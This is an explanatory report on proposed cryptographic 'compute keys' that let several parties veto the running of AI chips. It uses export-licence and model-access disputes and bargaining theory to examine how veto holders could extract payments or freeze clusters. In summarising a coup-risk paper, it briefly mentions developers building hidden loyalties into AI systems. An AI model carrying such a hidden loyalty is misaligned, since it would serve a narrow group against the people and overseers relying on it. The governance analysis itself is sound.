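# Veto holders using control over AI compute as hold-up leverage

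## What compute keys are and how one can become a lever

A compute key is a secret cryptographic key whose holder has a say in whether a set of AI chips may run. Researchers in AI governance have proposed locking the largest AI clusters with such keys and dividing the keys among independent parties, so that no single leader or company could use the clusters to seize power illegitimately. But a party whose consent is needed to run a cluster can also refuse for reasons unrelated to any seizure of power, then demand something in return for its consent.

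*Compute* means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips attract would-be regulators. Large clusters draw so much power that outsiders can find them, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and anyone can count chips and measure their speed. The other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and trained models) are files, which are easy to copy. Few firms make the hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. If those firms built in a lock, it would reach nearly every new chip.

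### Chips that run only on signed permission

The lock relies on digital signatures. The owner of a private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine but cannot forge one. An *operating licence* is a signed, expiring permission addressed to a chip. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works the idea out at circuit level. His design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, and each block goes through the same cycle:

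1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever grants permission.
2. That authoriser signs a licence valid for this nonce alone, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit, and adds a set amount to a counter, the usage allowance.
4. Each operation that the block lets through subtracts one from the counter. At zero the block stops doing its small job, such as routing data packets, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

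The counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. He chose the design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a shielded room without an internet connection. Silence counts as refusal, so an authoriser who wants to stop a cluster need only wait.

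How long the wait lasts depends on the licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider family of such schemes, known as offline licensing, as combining a licence, a meter that tracks use (such as clock cycles, energy or memory traffic) and a throttle that acts when the licence runs out. Small licences force the owner to come back often, which gives the authoriser more control. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection. The throttle can also slow a chip instead of stopping it. In one scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its performance.

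Petrie's basic licence grants an amount of computation without specifying its purpose. He leaves a finer version, which would permit only particular models or workloads, to future work. Until someone builds that version, an authoriser who objects to one job on a cluster can stop it only by stopping everything else there.

All of this power belongs to whoever holds the signing key. *Resourced Authority*, an August 2026 paper on governing deployed AI agents, identifies the holder of the key that the chip trusts as the governing authority, and therefore treats custody of the key as "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail".

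### Why divide the key

A person who held the only key could start or stop any job. The obvious remedy is to issue several keys. A *keyholder* is a party whose signature counts towards permission, and the *authorisation rule* sets which groups of keyholders are enough to grant it. The usual rule is *k-of-n*, which requires signatures from any k of the n keyholders. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the five can license the cluster, even if the other two refuse.

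Under any such rule, a *grabbing coalition* is a set of keyholders large enough to authorise a *grab* by themselves. A grab is a group's use of the compute to seize or entrench power illegitimately. A *blocking coalition* is a set of keyholders whose joint refusal stops authorisation. A *veto holder* is a keyholder who can block authorisation alone. Under a k-of-n rule, a keyholder has a veto only when every holder must sign.

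Petrie proposes a quorum of independent parties to protect the signing key from theft. The more ambitious case for sharing control comes from worries about coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that surpass top human experts, they say, could remove that dependence. Leaders could staff an army or a ministry with AI that is loyal to them alone, or developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then adopt. A few executives or officials might also keep exclusive access to the most capable systems for weapons design, hacking and strategy. Among other remedies, they propose that AI projects share their capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access.

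Their summary of recommendations doesn't include a lock on chips. But a lock would extend their reasoning to hardware, since it would give a few outsiders the power to refuse that soldiers and clerks would have lost. It protects against a power grab only to the extent that the grab needs the locked chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. A plotter who already has the trained model and some unlocked chips can therefore run it without anyone's permission. A plot that depends on millions of copies working at once, the scale that worries Forethought, still needs big clusters, so the keys would constrain it.

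The best-known version of the idea comes from Sastry and colleagues, who propose distributing control over a "start switch" for the largest training runs, with digital "votes" and "vetoes" deciding how anyone may use large amounts of compute. Chips would begin to process a workload only once all the parties had signed it. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold these rights. Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent the permissive action link, which keeps a nuclear weapon locked until several authorised people act together. They call the proposal speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it.

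They write that the mechanism can be seen as diffusing power, because no actor can go ahead alone, but that it could also put "enormous power in the hands of every party that has the right to veto". They note that well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable projects, including some that served the aims the vetoes were meant to protect.

The nuclear comparison leaves out part of the danger. On an ordinary day, nobody loses anything when an officer declines to unlock a warhead, but hospitals, companies and ministries use data centres every hour. Someone who refuses to unlock a data centre knows that the refusal will start to cost other people money as soon as the licences run out.

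### Hold-up, in two forms

*Hold-up* means withholding needed consent for gain. Economists use the word for a partner who waits until the other side has sunk its money into a joint venture and then reopens the terms. Compute fits this pattern closely because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars, and their owners will have spent the money long before most licence renewals fall due.

It comes in two forms. In *extraction* the holder wants a price and will sign on receiving it. In a *freeze* the holder gains from the stoppage itself. These invented cases show how each might look from three likely keyholders:

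| Keyholder | Extraction | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| An allied state | Signs this month's licence once the host country drops a tariff on its steel | Keeps refusing while its own AI company catches up with the host's |
| An international body | Signs once member states give its inspectors powers that they voted down at the founding conference | Keeps refusing because most of its members have no advanced AI industry and want nobody to pull further ahead |
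| A minority faction, such as an opposition party with a key by law | Signs once the majority pays for a project in its home region | Keeps refusing until election day, because a stalled national AI programme hurts the government |

The difference matters in practice because extraction ends when someone meets the holder's demand and the chips come back on. A holder that profits from the stoppage will end it only for something worth more, and may not want to bargain at all. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a holder that wants a freeze can always make a demand it knows nobody will accept.

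### The same refusal on a two-key lock

The smallest possible lock shows why a designer cannot simply forbid hold-up. Suppose a government and an allied state each hold one key to a national cluster. Both must sign each licence, which lasts a week.

The head of government orders that the cluster be used to direct the surveillance and arrest of the opposition. The ally learns of the plan and does not sign, as the lock was designed to allow. Within a week the counters reach zero and the chips stop.

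In a quiet year, the same cluster might be screening drug candidates and processing tax returns when the ally refuses to sign because it wants a larger fishing quota. Within a week, the counters reach zero and the chips stop.

The security blocks receive no signature whether the ally refuses over the fishing quota or over the arrests, and they cannot detect its motive. Any rule that removed the ally's power over the quota would also remove its power over the arrests. If either signature were enough, the ally could no longer use the cluster as leverage, but the head of government could run the arrests alone. With two keys, the only options are to require one signature or both. With more keys, a designer can require several signatures and still make any one refusal harmless, although a large enough group of refusers would then have the same power the ally had.

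Licences that name a workload would help somewhat. The ally could refuse to sign for the arrests and still sign for the drug screening, and refusing the drug screening would look much worse. But it could still refuse, and it would need to see what the cluster runs. Sastry and colleagues, who treat this as a separate problem, note that holders need enough information to judge a training run, but that some of the details may be commercially or personally sensitive. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that prove a claim about a run without revealing anything else about it.

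A missing signature does not always mean that someone has refused. The ally's signing office may have lost its connection. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Under a rule that requires every signature, the permanent loss of one holder's key would have the same effect. Even a refusal may be sincere but mistaken, if the ally took an ordinary security exercise for the start of a coup. The chips don't show which of these has happened, so the people involved have to work it out.

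### The hardware at the end of 2026

No multiparty lock on AI compute is known to be in use as of early December 2026. In April, Ansari (2026) rated 20 governance mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. He rated multiparty cryptographic control of training runs as speculative and wrote, "No prototype exists." His open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them does not respond. The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) proposal describes a tamper-resistant component that would make a chip obey signed, updatable rules. The proposal would require the approval of all or most of a set of governments, and it also still needs research and development.

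Single-authority locks are slightly further along. Ansari ranks hardware off-switches like Petrie's one step above speculative, meaning that the designs are plausible but have no working prototypes. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock features of a chip and shows that signed permission can work as a product. However, one vendor does all the signing, and the scheme was built for paying customers. A lock against a grab would have to withstand a government with physical possession of the chips. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts, including keys fused in at manufacture and firmware that the chip checks at start-up.

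Time is the other obstacle. Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take four more years to spread widely. On those figures, a programme begun in January 2027 would reach wide deployment between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without any lock keeps growing in the meantime.

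Planners of international agreements have focused more on switches than on dividing control over them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements. Four include kill switches, four include approval by an authority before training, and three include offline licensing. Their catalogue has no separate category for permissions that several parties must sign.

Recent US lawmaking concerns locating chips and shutting down models, mostly under a single authority. In July, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Models would keep running unless the department acted, the reverse of a deadman's switch, which shuts a system down when no one acts.

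The Chip Security Act has gone further in Congress. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill has not yet passed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, but it would not give anyone the means to switch off a diverted chip.

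Nvidia will require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, or roughly one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips if the counts of processors and frontier chips are comparable.

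The plan closest to signed permission comes from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois. He intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, with each processor verifying its licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). As Infobae describes it, his outline does not divide the signing among several parties. If one government held the only key, it would hold a veto over every chip the law covered, at home and abroad. In his entry on remote disablement, Ansari calls such authority a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable.

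## Cases in which chips, cloud or model access was withheld for gain

No multiparty compute lock is in use, so there is no record of a keyholder misusing one. However, governments and companies have withheld other kinds of consent that someone else's AI plans depended on, such as export licences, import permits, an investor's approval and a supply contract. Designers of a compute lock can use what these parties asked for, and the reasons they gave, to start listing who might refuse consent and what they might want in return.

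### Licences and approvals with a price

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, citing their military uses. Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip designed to fall within the limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use.

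The government issued the licences that August, and in return Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. President Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated him down to 15%. Lawyers objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export-control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Nvidia's quarterly filing at the end of August reported that officials had an "expectation" of receiving the money, but no published regulation required it, and Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under the licences.

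Requiring Nvidia to hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for an export licence was extraction. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger the chip posed to US security, and if the chip posed no danger, Nvidia should not have needed a licence.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more capable chip, to approved Chinese buyers in return for a higher cut of 25%. The Commerce Department wrote the policy into a rule in January 2026, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Chinese buyers must follow export-compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity that goes to US customers. The government now collects the 25% as a tariff on chips that enter the US before going on to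 China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requirement brings the chips into the US, which allows the government to charge the tariff. Taxing imports also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which may be why the government collects the money this way.

A few of those conditions are ordinary security measures, but the tariff is a price and the volume cap protects American buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the package as a whole, arguing that controls should keep up with changes in technology and that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. The same list of demands often covers both safety and money, which makes it hard to tell which one is behind a refusal.

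The United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States in return for access to AI chips that needed US licences. In May 2025 the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. According to the White House, the Emirates would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and would bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep the technology from leaking.

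Months passed without licences. American officials said they were worried about chips reaching China, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that autumn that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also waiting for the Emirates to finalise its promised investments. Bloomberg reported the first approvals in October, after the Emirates had made concrete plans to match the chips with investment dollar for dollar. In November the Commerce Department cleared G42, the leading Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Emirates didn't retaliate, at least in public. Concern about leaks can explain the new security rules but not the wait for investment, because an Emirati-financed data centre in America doesn't prevent chips in Abu Dhabi from being sent to China.

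Microsoft had leverage over OpenAI as an investor. It had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, which needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. OpenAI also had a deadline, because a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if the change did not happen by the end of 2025. The talks became so bitter that OpenAI executives discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive conduct, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025.

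Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. Microsoft never said publicly that it was holding out for a price, and any investor asked to exchange its rights would bargain. The case still counts as extraction, since Microsoft signed once it had its terms. This was lawful and perhaps fair, but a keyholder could also withhold its signature until it gets the terms it wants, which is a problem for anyone designing a veto over AI compute.

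### A freeze at the Chinese border

Selling Nvidia's H200 in China required Washington's approval to export and Beijing's approval to import, so meeting US terms was not enough. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the US had licensed a wider group of buyers, but deliveries remained negligible. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

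Beijing let the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips through in August, deciding case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong waiting for import approval, according to unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

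This looks like a freeze, because Beijing has made no public demand that Nvidia or Washington could meet to release the chips, and it gains from the stoppage itself. Every H200 that stays in Hong Kong leaves room for a Chinese processor. CNA attributes the refusals to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology; the two ministries concerned did not respond to requests for comment. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. The companies that wanted the chips bore the cost, and by the end of October mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier.

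On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She gave no reason for the halt. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the Trump administration had moved a day earlier to tighten its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, and Nvidia was by then setting up a board committee on national security. US pressure may therefore have contributed as much to the halt as Beijing did. Nvidia expects the trade, to which Washington's 25% applies, to be worth nothing in the near term.

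If several key holders must all consent to the use of AI compute, paying one of them does not end a stoppage while another gains from it. A holder's motive can also change after it has acquired its power. In 2022 the US government wanted to keep advanced AI chips out of China and would not have allowed their export for any payment. By August 2025 it was selling permission to export chips to China for a percentage of the revenue.

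### Two disputed cases

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied in a company post that its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that such features would help hackers.

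Purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip collapsed even though nobody has published evidence that anyone could switch it off remotely. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers to pause production in late August, and the company sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

It is hard to say how much of that drop came from fear of a shutdown. Beijing already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation may have been a pretext for a freeze it would have imposed anyway. The worry had some basis, though. Infobae reported in 2026 that Nvidia had privately told a US congressman that it can track its chips, although that does not mean it can shut them down. Anyone designing a compute lock has to address the worry whatever its source, because the lock would be a real version of what Beijing alleged. A foreign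 buyer that refused a chip over a suspected switch is unlikely to accept one with a documented switch unless the buyer has some say over it.

The Cursor case is contested for a different reason. OpenAI is clearly withholding its models, but its motive is unclear. Cursor is a popular AI coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI company xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime.

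OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites two earlier breaches by companies now inside SpaceX to explain the decision. Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI added that its upcoming model, Astra, gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used its technology.

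The refusal did Cursor limited harm. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, in a post quoted in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts or gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's clouds. Anthropic, whose Claude models also run in Cursor, said it would keep adding computing capacity for them there.

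OpenAI kept access open past the deadline, extending it on 12 November without naming a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family in it, including Astra. OpenAI obtained stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both teams, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Neither side disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

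Three explanations fit these facts. OpenAI may have meant what it wrote, since the earlier breaches are real, it gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and it came back once it had better safeguards. It may have wanted to weaken a rival, since it sells its own coding tools and xAI competes with it directly. Or it may have used the notice to bargain. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer, but nothing confirms either guess.

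On balance, the freeze is the weakest of the three cases. A company set on hurting Cursor would probably not have let users keep access through their own accounts, or settled within a month of the deadline. But that access also casts doubt on the stated worry, because OpenAI's outputs would still have appeared inside SpaceX's product. Without the text of the agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether the worry was sincere or a bargaining tactic. They would have the same trouble judging a keyholder that refused to sign, cited security, and resumed signing after private talks.

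### What the refused party kept

These measures were much milder than control of a key would be, mainly because they affected new supply. Washington could block the next shipment of chips to China, but the chips already there kept running. A key holder who refused to sign would stop chips that a country already owns.

| Case | What the refused party still had | Its way round the refusal |
|---|---|---|
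| US licences for sales to China | Every chip it had already bought | Middlemen, and weaker chips within the export limits |
| US licences for the Emirates | Chips already in the country | None of similar quality, so it waited and paid |
| Microsoft's approval | OpenAI's existing structure and cloud contract | New computing deals with other cloud companies |
| Beijing's import permits | Chips already on the mainland | Middlemen, and data centres abroad |
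| OpenAI's notice to Cursor | Existing models for 76 days, then an extension | Other companies' models, and users' own OpenAI accounts |
| An ally's key in a two-key lock with weekly licences | At most a week of computing | Chips without a lock |

The last row is the hypothetical lock from the fishing-quota example. The owner in that example has the least time and the fewest alternatives, so it would probably give in sooner, or to a larger demand, than any party in the rows above. The sums paid in the real cases are therefore a poor guide to what a keyholder could get.

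These cases also differ from a shared veto scheme in how many parties could refuse. In every case except the H200, only one party's consent mattered. Two governments' consent mattered for the H200, but they weren't members of one scheme voting on one licence. The cases therefore don't show how a 3-of-5 rule would work, or whether two holders would refuse together. The vetoes in the EU and the World Trade Organization are closer precedents for disputes among many holders.

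The refusers also had different duties from a keyholder. Microsoft and OpenAI were free to pursue their own commercial interests, whereas a keyholder would receive its power only to stop a grab. That might make a selfish refusal more embarrassing for a keyholder, and so rarer. We can only guess how much rarer, because none of these parties had ever promised to consent. Nobody in the five cases was trying to stop a grab either. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses of its models comes closer to that. Finally, these cases include only disputes that reached the newspapers, not consents that were quietly given or sold, so they can't show how often abuse happens.

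### Chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that most traffic in trade and communication networks passes through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can cut off an adversary (the *chokepoint effect*) or watch what passes through (the *panopticon effect*). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the EU and the United States, and US authorities had earlier used its records to trace terrorist finance. Farrell and Newman add that a state also needs suitable laws and agencies, so some states have hubs they cannot use.

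A compute key would, by design, let its holder stop the cluster and, if it had to inspect a workload before signing, learn what the cluster's owner was doing. An ally whose own AI company trails the host's would value that information even if it never refused a licence.

Economists measure how close a market is to a chokepoint with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. One supplier with the whole market gives 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 2,500. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to each layer of the AI supply chain:

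| Layer | HHI |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | close to 9,800 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |

US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The table fits the cases well. OpenAI's notice to Cursor affected the top layer, where rivals were ready to replace OpenAI, and it did Cursor little harm. The US controls on chips rely on the lower layers, where buyers often have no other supplier. Akimitsu also finds that a higher price for a scarce input barely changes the cost of the finished product, because the input is such a small part of that cost. The danger is losing the input altogether. A veto holder in a compute lock scores 10,000 however concentrated the market is,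 because no other party can supply its signature.

A standard formula shows how steeply the danger rises. Suppose a buyer spreads its budget over several suppliers whose products can partly replace one another. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily they do. If a supplier with a share *s* of the buyer's spending vanishes, the same budget buys only this fraction of what it bought before:

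(1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

With an illustrative σ of 3, the exponent is one half and the fraction is the square root of 1 − s. Losing a supplier with 5% of the spending leaves the buyer with 97% of its former purchases. Losing one with 50% leaves 71%, one with 90% leaves 32%, and one with 99% leaves 10%. Losing a veto holder, for which s = 1, leaves zero. The last few points of market share also matter most at other values of σ above 1. The formula is only a sketch, and the true σ for AI chips is probably lower in the short run, which would make the losses worse.

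*A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models a dominant state, the hegemon, whose power comes from making threats jointly across separate relationships. A target accepts a demand that hurts it as long as being cut off would hurt more. If the hegemon can threaten to withdraw loans, chips and market access together, the target has more to lose and will accept a larger demand. In the model, the demands that serve the hegemon best are often mark-ups, tariffs and trade restrictions, which is a fair description of Washington's 15%, 25% and volume cap.

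The main worry with keys is that a holder could combine a refusal to sign with other threats. An allied state that holds a key also trades with the host country, shares intelligence with it and perhaps hosts its troops, so withholding a signature could add to other pressure on the host even if it would not be decisive alone. A holder with few other dealings with the host, such as a small technical body, has fewer threats to combine.

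### Stockpiles and substitutes

A target that has been coerced once will try to depend less on the supplier. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a companion paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, models this response. Because a hegemon's power grows disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply, a little diversification away from a near-monopoly can give a country much more security. In the formula above, cutting a supplier's share from 99% to 90% raises what survives a cutoff from 10% to 32%, while cutting it from 50% to 41% raises it only from 71% to 77%. Each country protects itself without counting the trade that others lose, so together they split the world economy more than any of them would like.

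The quickest defence against losing access to chips is to buy them early. Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, shortly before Washington began to require licences for them. A stockpile helps only for a while, though, because chips age and models get larger.

Substituting other chips takes longer, but its effects last. CNA reported that by the autumn of 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, less powerful Nvidia cards that meet the export rules, at a total list price above $35 billion. Beijing meanwhile steered inference towards Chinese processors, and James judged in August that the H200 had come too late to win the market back from Chinese chipmakers. The shift in the four years since the first controls is large but incomplete. Chinese chips still lack some of the H200's capabilities,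 which is why buyers were paying triple for it on the grey market.

OpenAI also reduced its dependence on Microsoft's cloud by signing computing contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google while the two companies were bargaining over OpenAI's restructuring. Cursor had to do little to find an alternative, because it already offered Claude.

Withholding access to compute therefore brings the largest gains early on, and each use shortens the time that the leverage lasts. A farsighted holder has some reason for restraint, but one that expects to lose its leverage anyway has a reason to use it now. A buyer that foresees the danger may refuse to invest at all.

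The only substitute for locked compute is hardware without a lock. If an ally refuses to unlock a government's chips because of a dispute over fishing quotas, and the government moves its work to unlocked chips, nobody can stop it from using the new cluster to run arrests.

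## How much a veto is worth to its holder

A user who wants to run a job on locked chips will pay no more for a signature than the difference between what the job is worth and what the user could achieve without the signature. The holder's share of that difference depends on how many other consents the user needs, which side delay hurts less, and whether the holder wants a payment at all.

### Money spent before the holders agree

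*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) traces hold-up to equipment that a firm builds to suit one trading partner. Such equipment is worth much less to anyone else, so the partner can push its price down towards that lower value. The paper calls the amount at risk an appropriable quasi-rent.

Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the change from having many possible partners to having one. In a compute lock, this happens when the manufacturer hardwires the public keys into the chips. The owner can argue about who the keyholders should be until then, but afterward the chips will accept only those keyholders' signatures.

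In 1990 Oliver Hart and John Moore studied how ownership affects investment when contracts can't cover every circumstance. People then bargain again after they have invested, and those who expect to share the returns invest too little. One of their results is that no more than one party should hold a veto over any asset, because a further veto weakens someone's incentive to invest without strengthening anyone else's. A lock with several mandatory signatures deliberately departs from this rule to protect against coups. Their model doesn't include coups, so it captures the lost investment but not that protection.

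### One run, three signatures

Suppose a run is worth 100 to its user and needs signatures from all three veto holders (a 3-of-3 rule). The holders don't care about the run and will sign for a payment. Since the run can't happen unless all four parties agree, a reasonable guess is that they split the 100 equally and the user keeps 25. Hart and Moore's method gives the same answer. It uses the Shapley value, which is the average of what a party adds by joining the deal, taken over every order in which the parties could join.

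Now suppose the user must first spend 30 on preparing data and fitting out part of the data centre. That money is gone whether or not anyone signs, so the parties still bargain over the full 100. The user would collect 25 and lose 5 overall. A user who foresees this does not start, so the run, which would have produced a net gain of 70, does not happen, and the holders, who hoped to share 75, get nothing.

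| Veto holders | User's equal share | Left after spending 30 | Does the user start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | 33.3 | 3.3 | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 25 | −5 | No |

Projects that do go ahead will also be smaller than they should be, because a user who keeps a quarter of the returns spends an extra dollar only if it brings in at least four.

Timing causes the loss. If the four parties had fixed their shares before the user spent anything, each would have received 17.5 of the 70 available, and the run would have gone ahead. The holders would therefore gain from committing to their shares early, if they could find a way to do so.

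Klein and colleagues discuss remedies for hold-up, including merger, enforceable long-term contracts and joint ownership. These remedies suit a compute lock badly. If the user merges with the keyholders, nobody independent is left to refuse a power grab. If the keyholders sign five years of licences in advance, they can't refuse one until the licences run out. A contract that obliged them to sign licences only for legitimate runs would keep the protection, but somebody would have to judge which runs are legitimate.

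Long contracts can also backfire. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, re-examined the best-known case in this literature, General Motors' 1919 contract to buy closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. On Klein's account, the contract was meant to protect Fisher, but demand grew much faster than expected and Fisher used the agreed price formula to overcharge GM. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Ronald Coase later disputed that any hold-up took place.

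### When any two of the three will do

Under a 2-of-3 rule the user can drop any holder who asks too much. We can make this exact using the *core*, the set of divisions of the gains in which no group of parties could do better by leaving and making its own deal. The user's share is u and the holders' shares are a, b and c. All are zero or more, and they add up to 100.

1. The user, A and B can complete the run without C, so together they can secure the whole 100. They will accept a division only if u + a + b is at least 100.
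2. All four shares add up to exactly 100, so c must be zero.
3. The user could equally make the deal with A and C, or with B and C. The same reasoning makes b zero and a zero.
4. The user therefore keeps 100. No group can improve on this, because no group can run anything without the user.

Under a 3-of-3 rule, the proof fails at the first step because no smaller group can complete the run. Every division is then in the core, including one that leaves the user nothing, and the equal split is only a guess about how the negotiations would end.

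If the rule requires A's signature plus either B's or C's, B and C still get nothing by the same argument, but it doesn't limit what A can get. The user and A divide the 100, and an equal split leaves each with 50.

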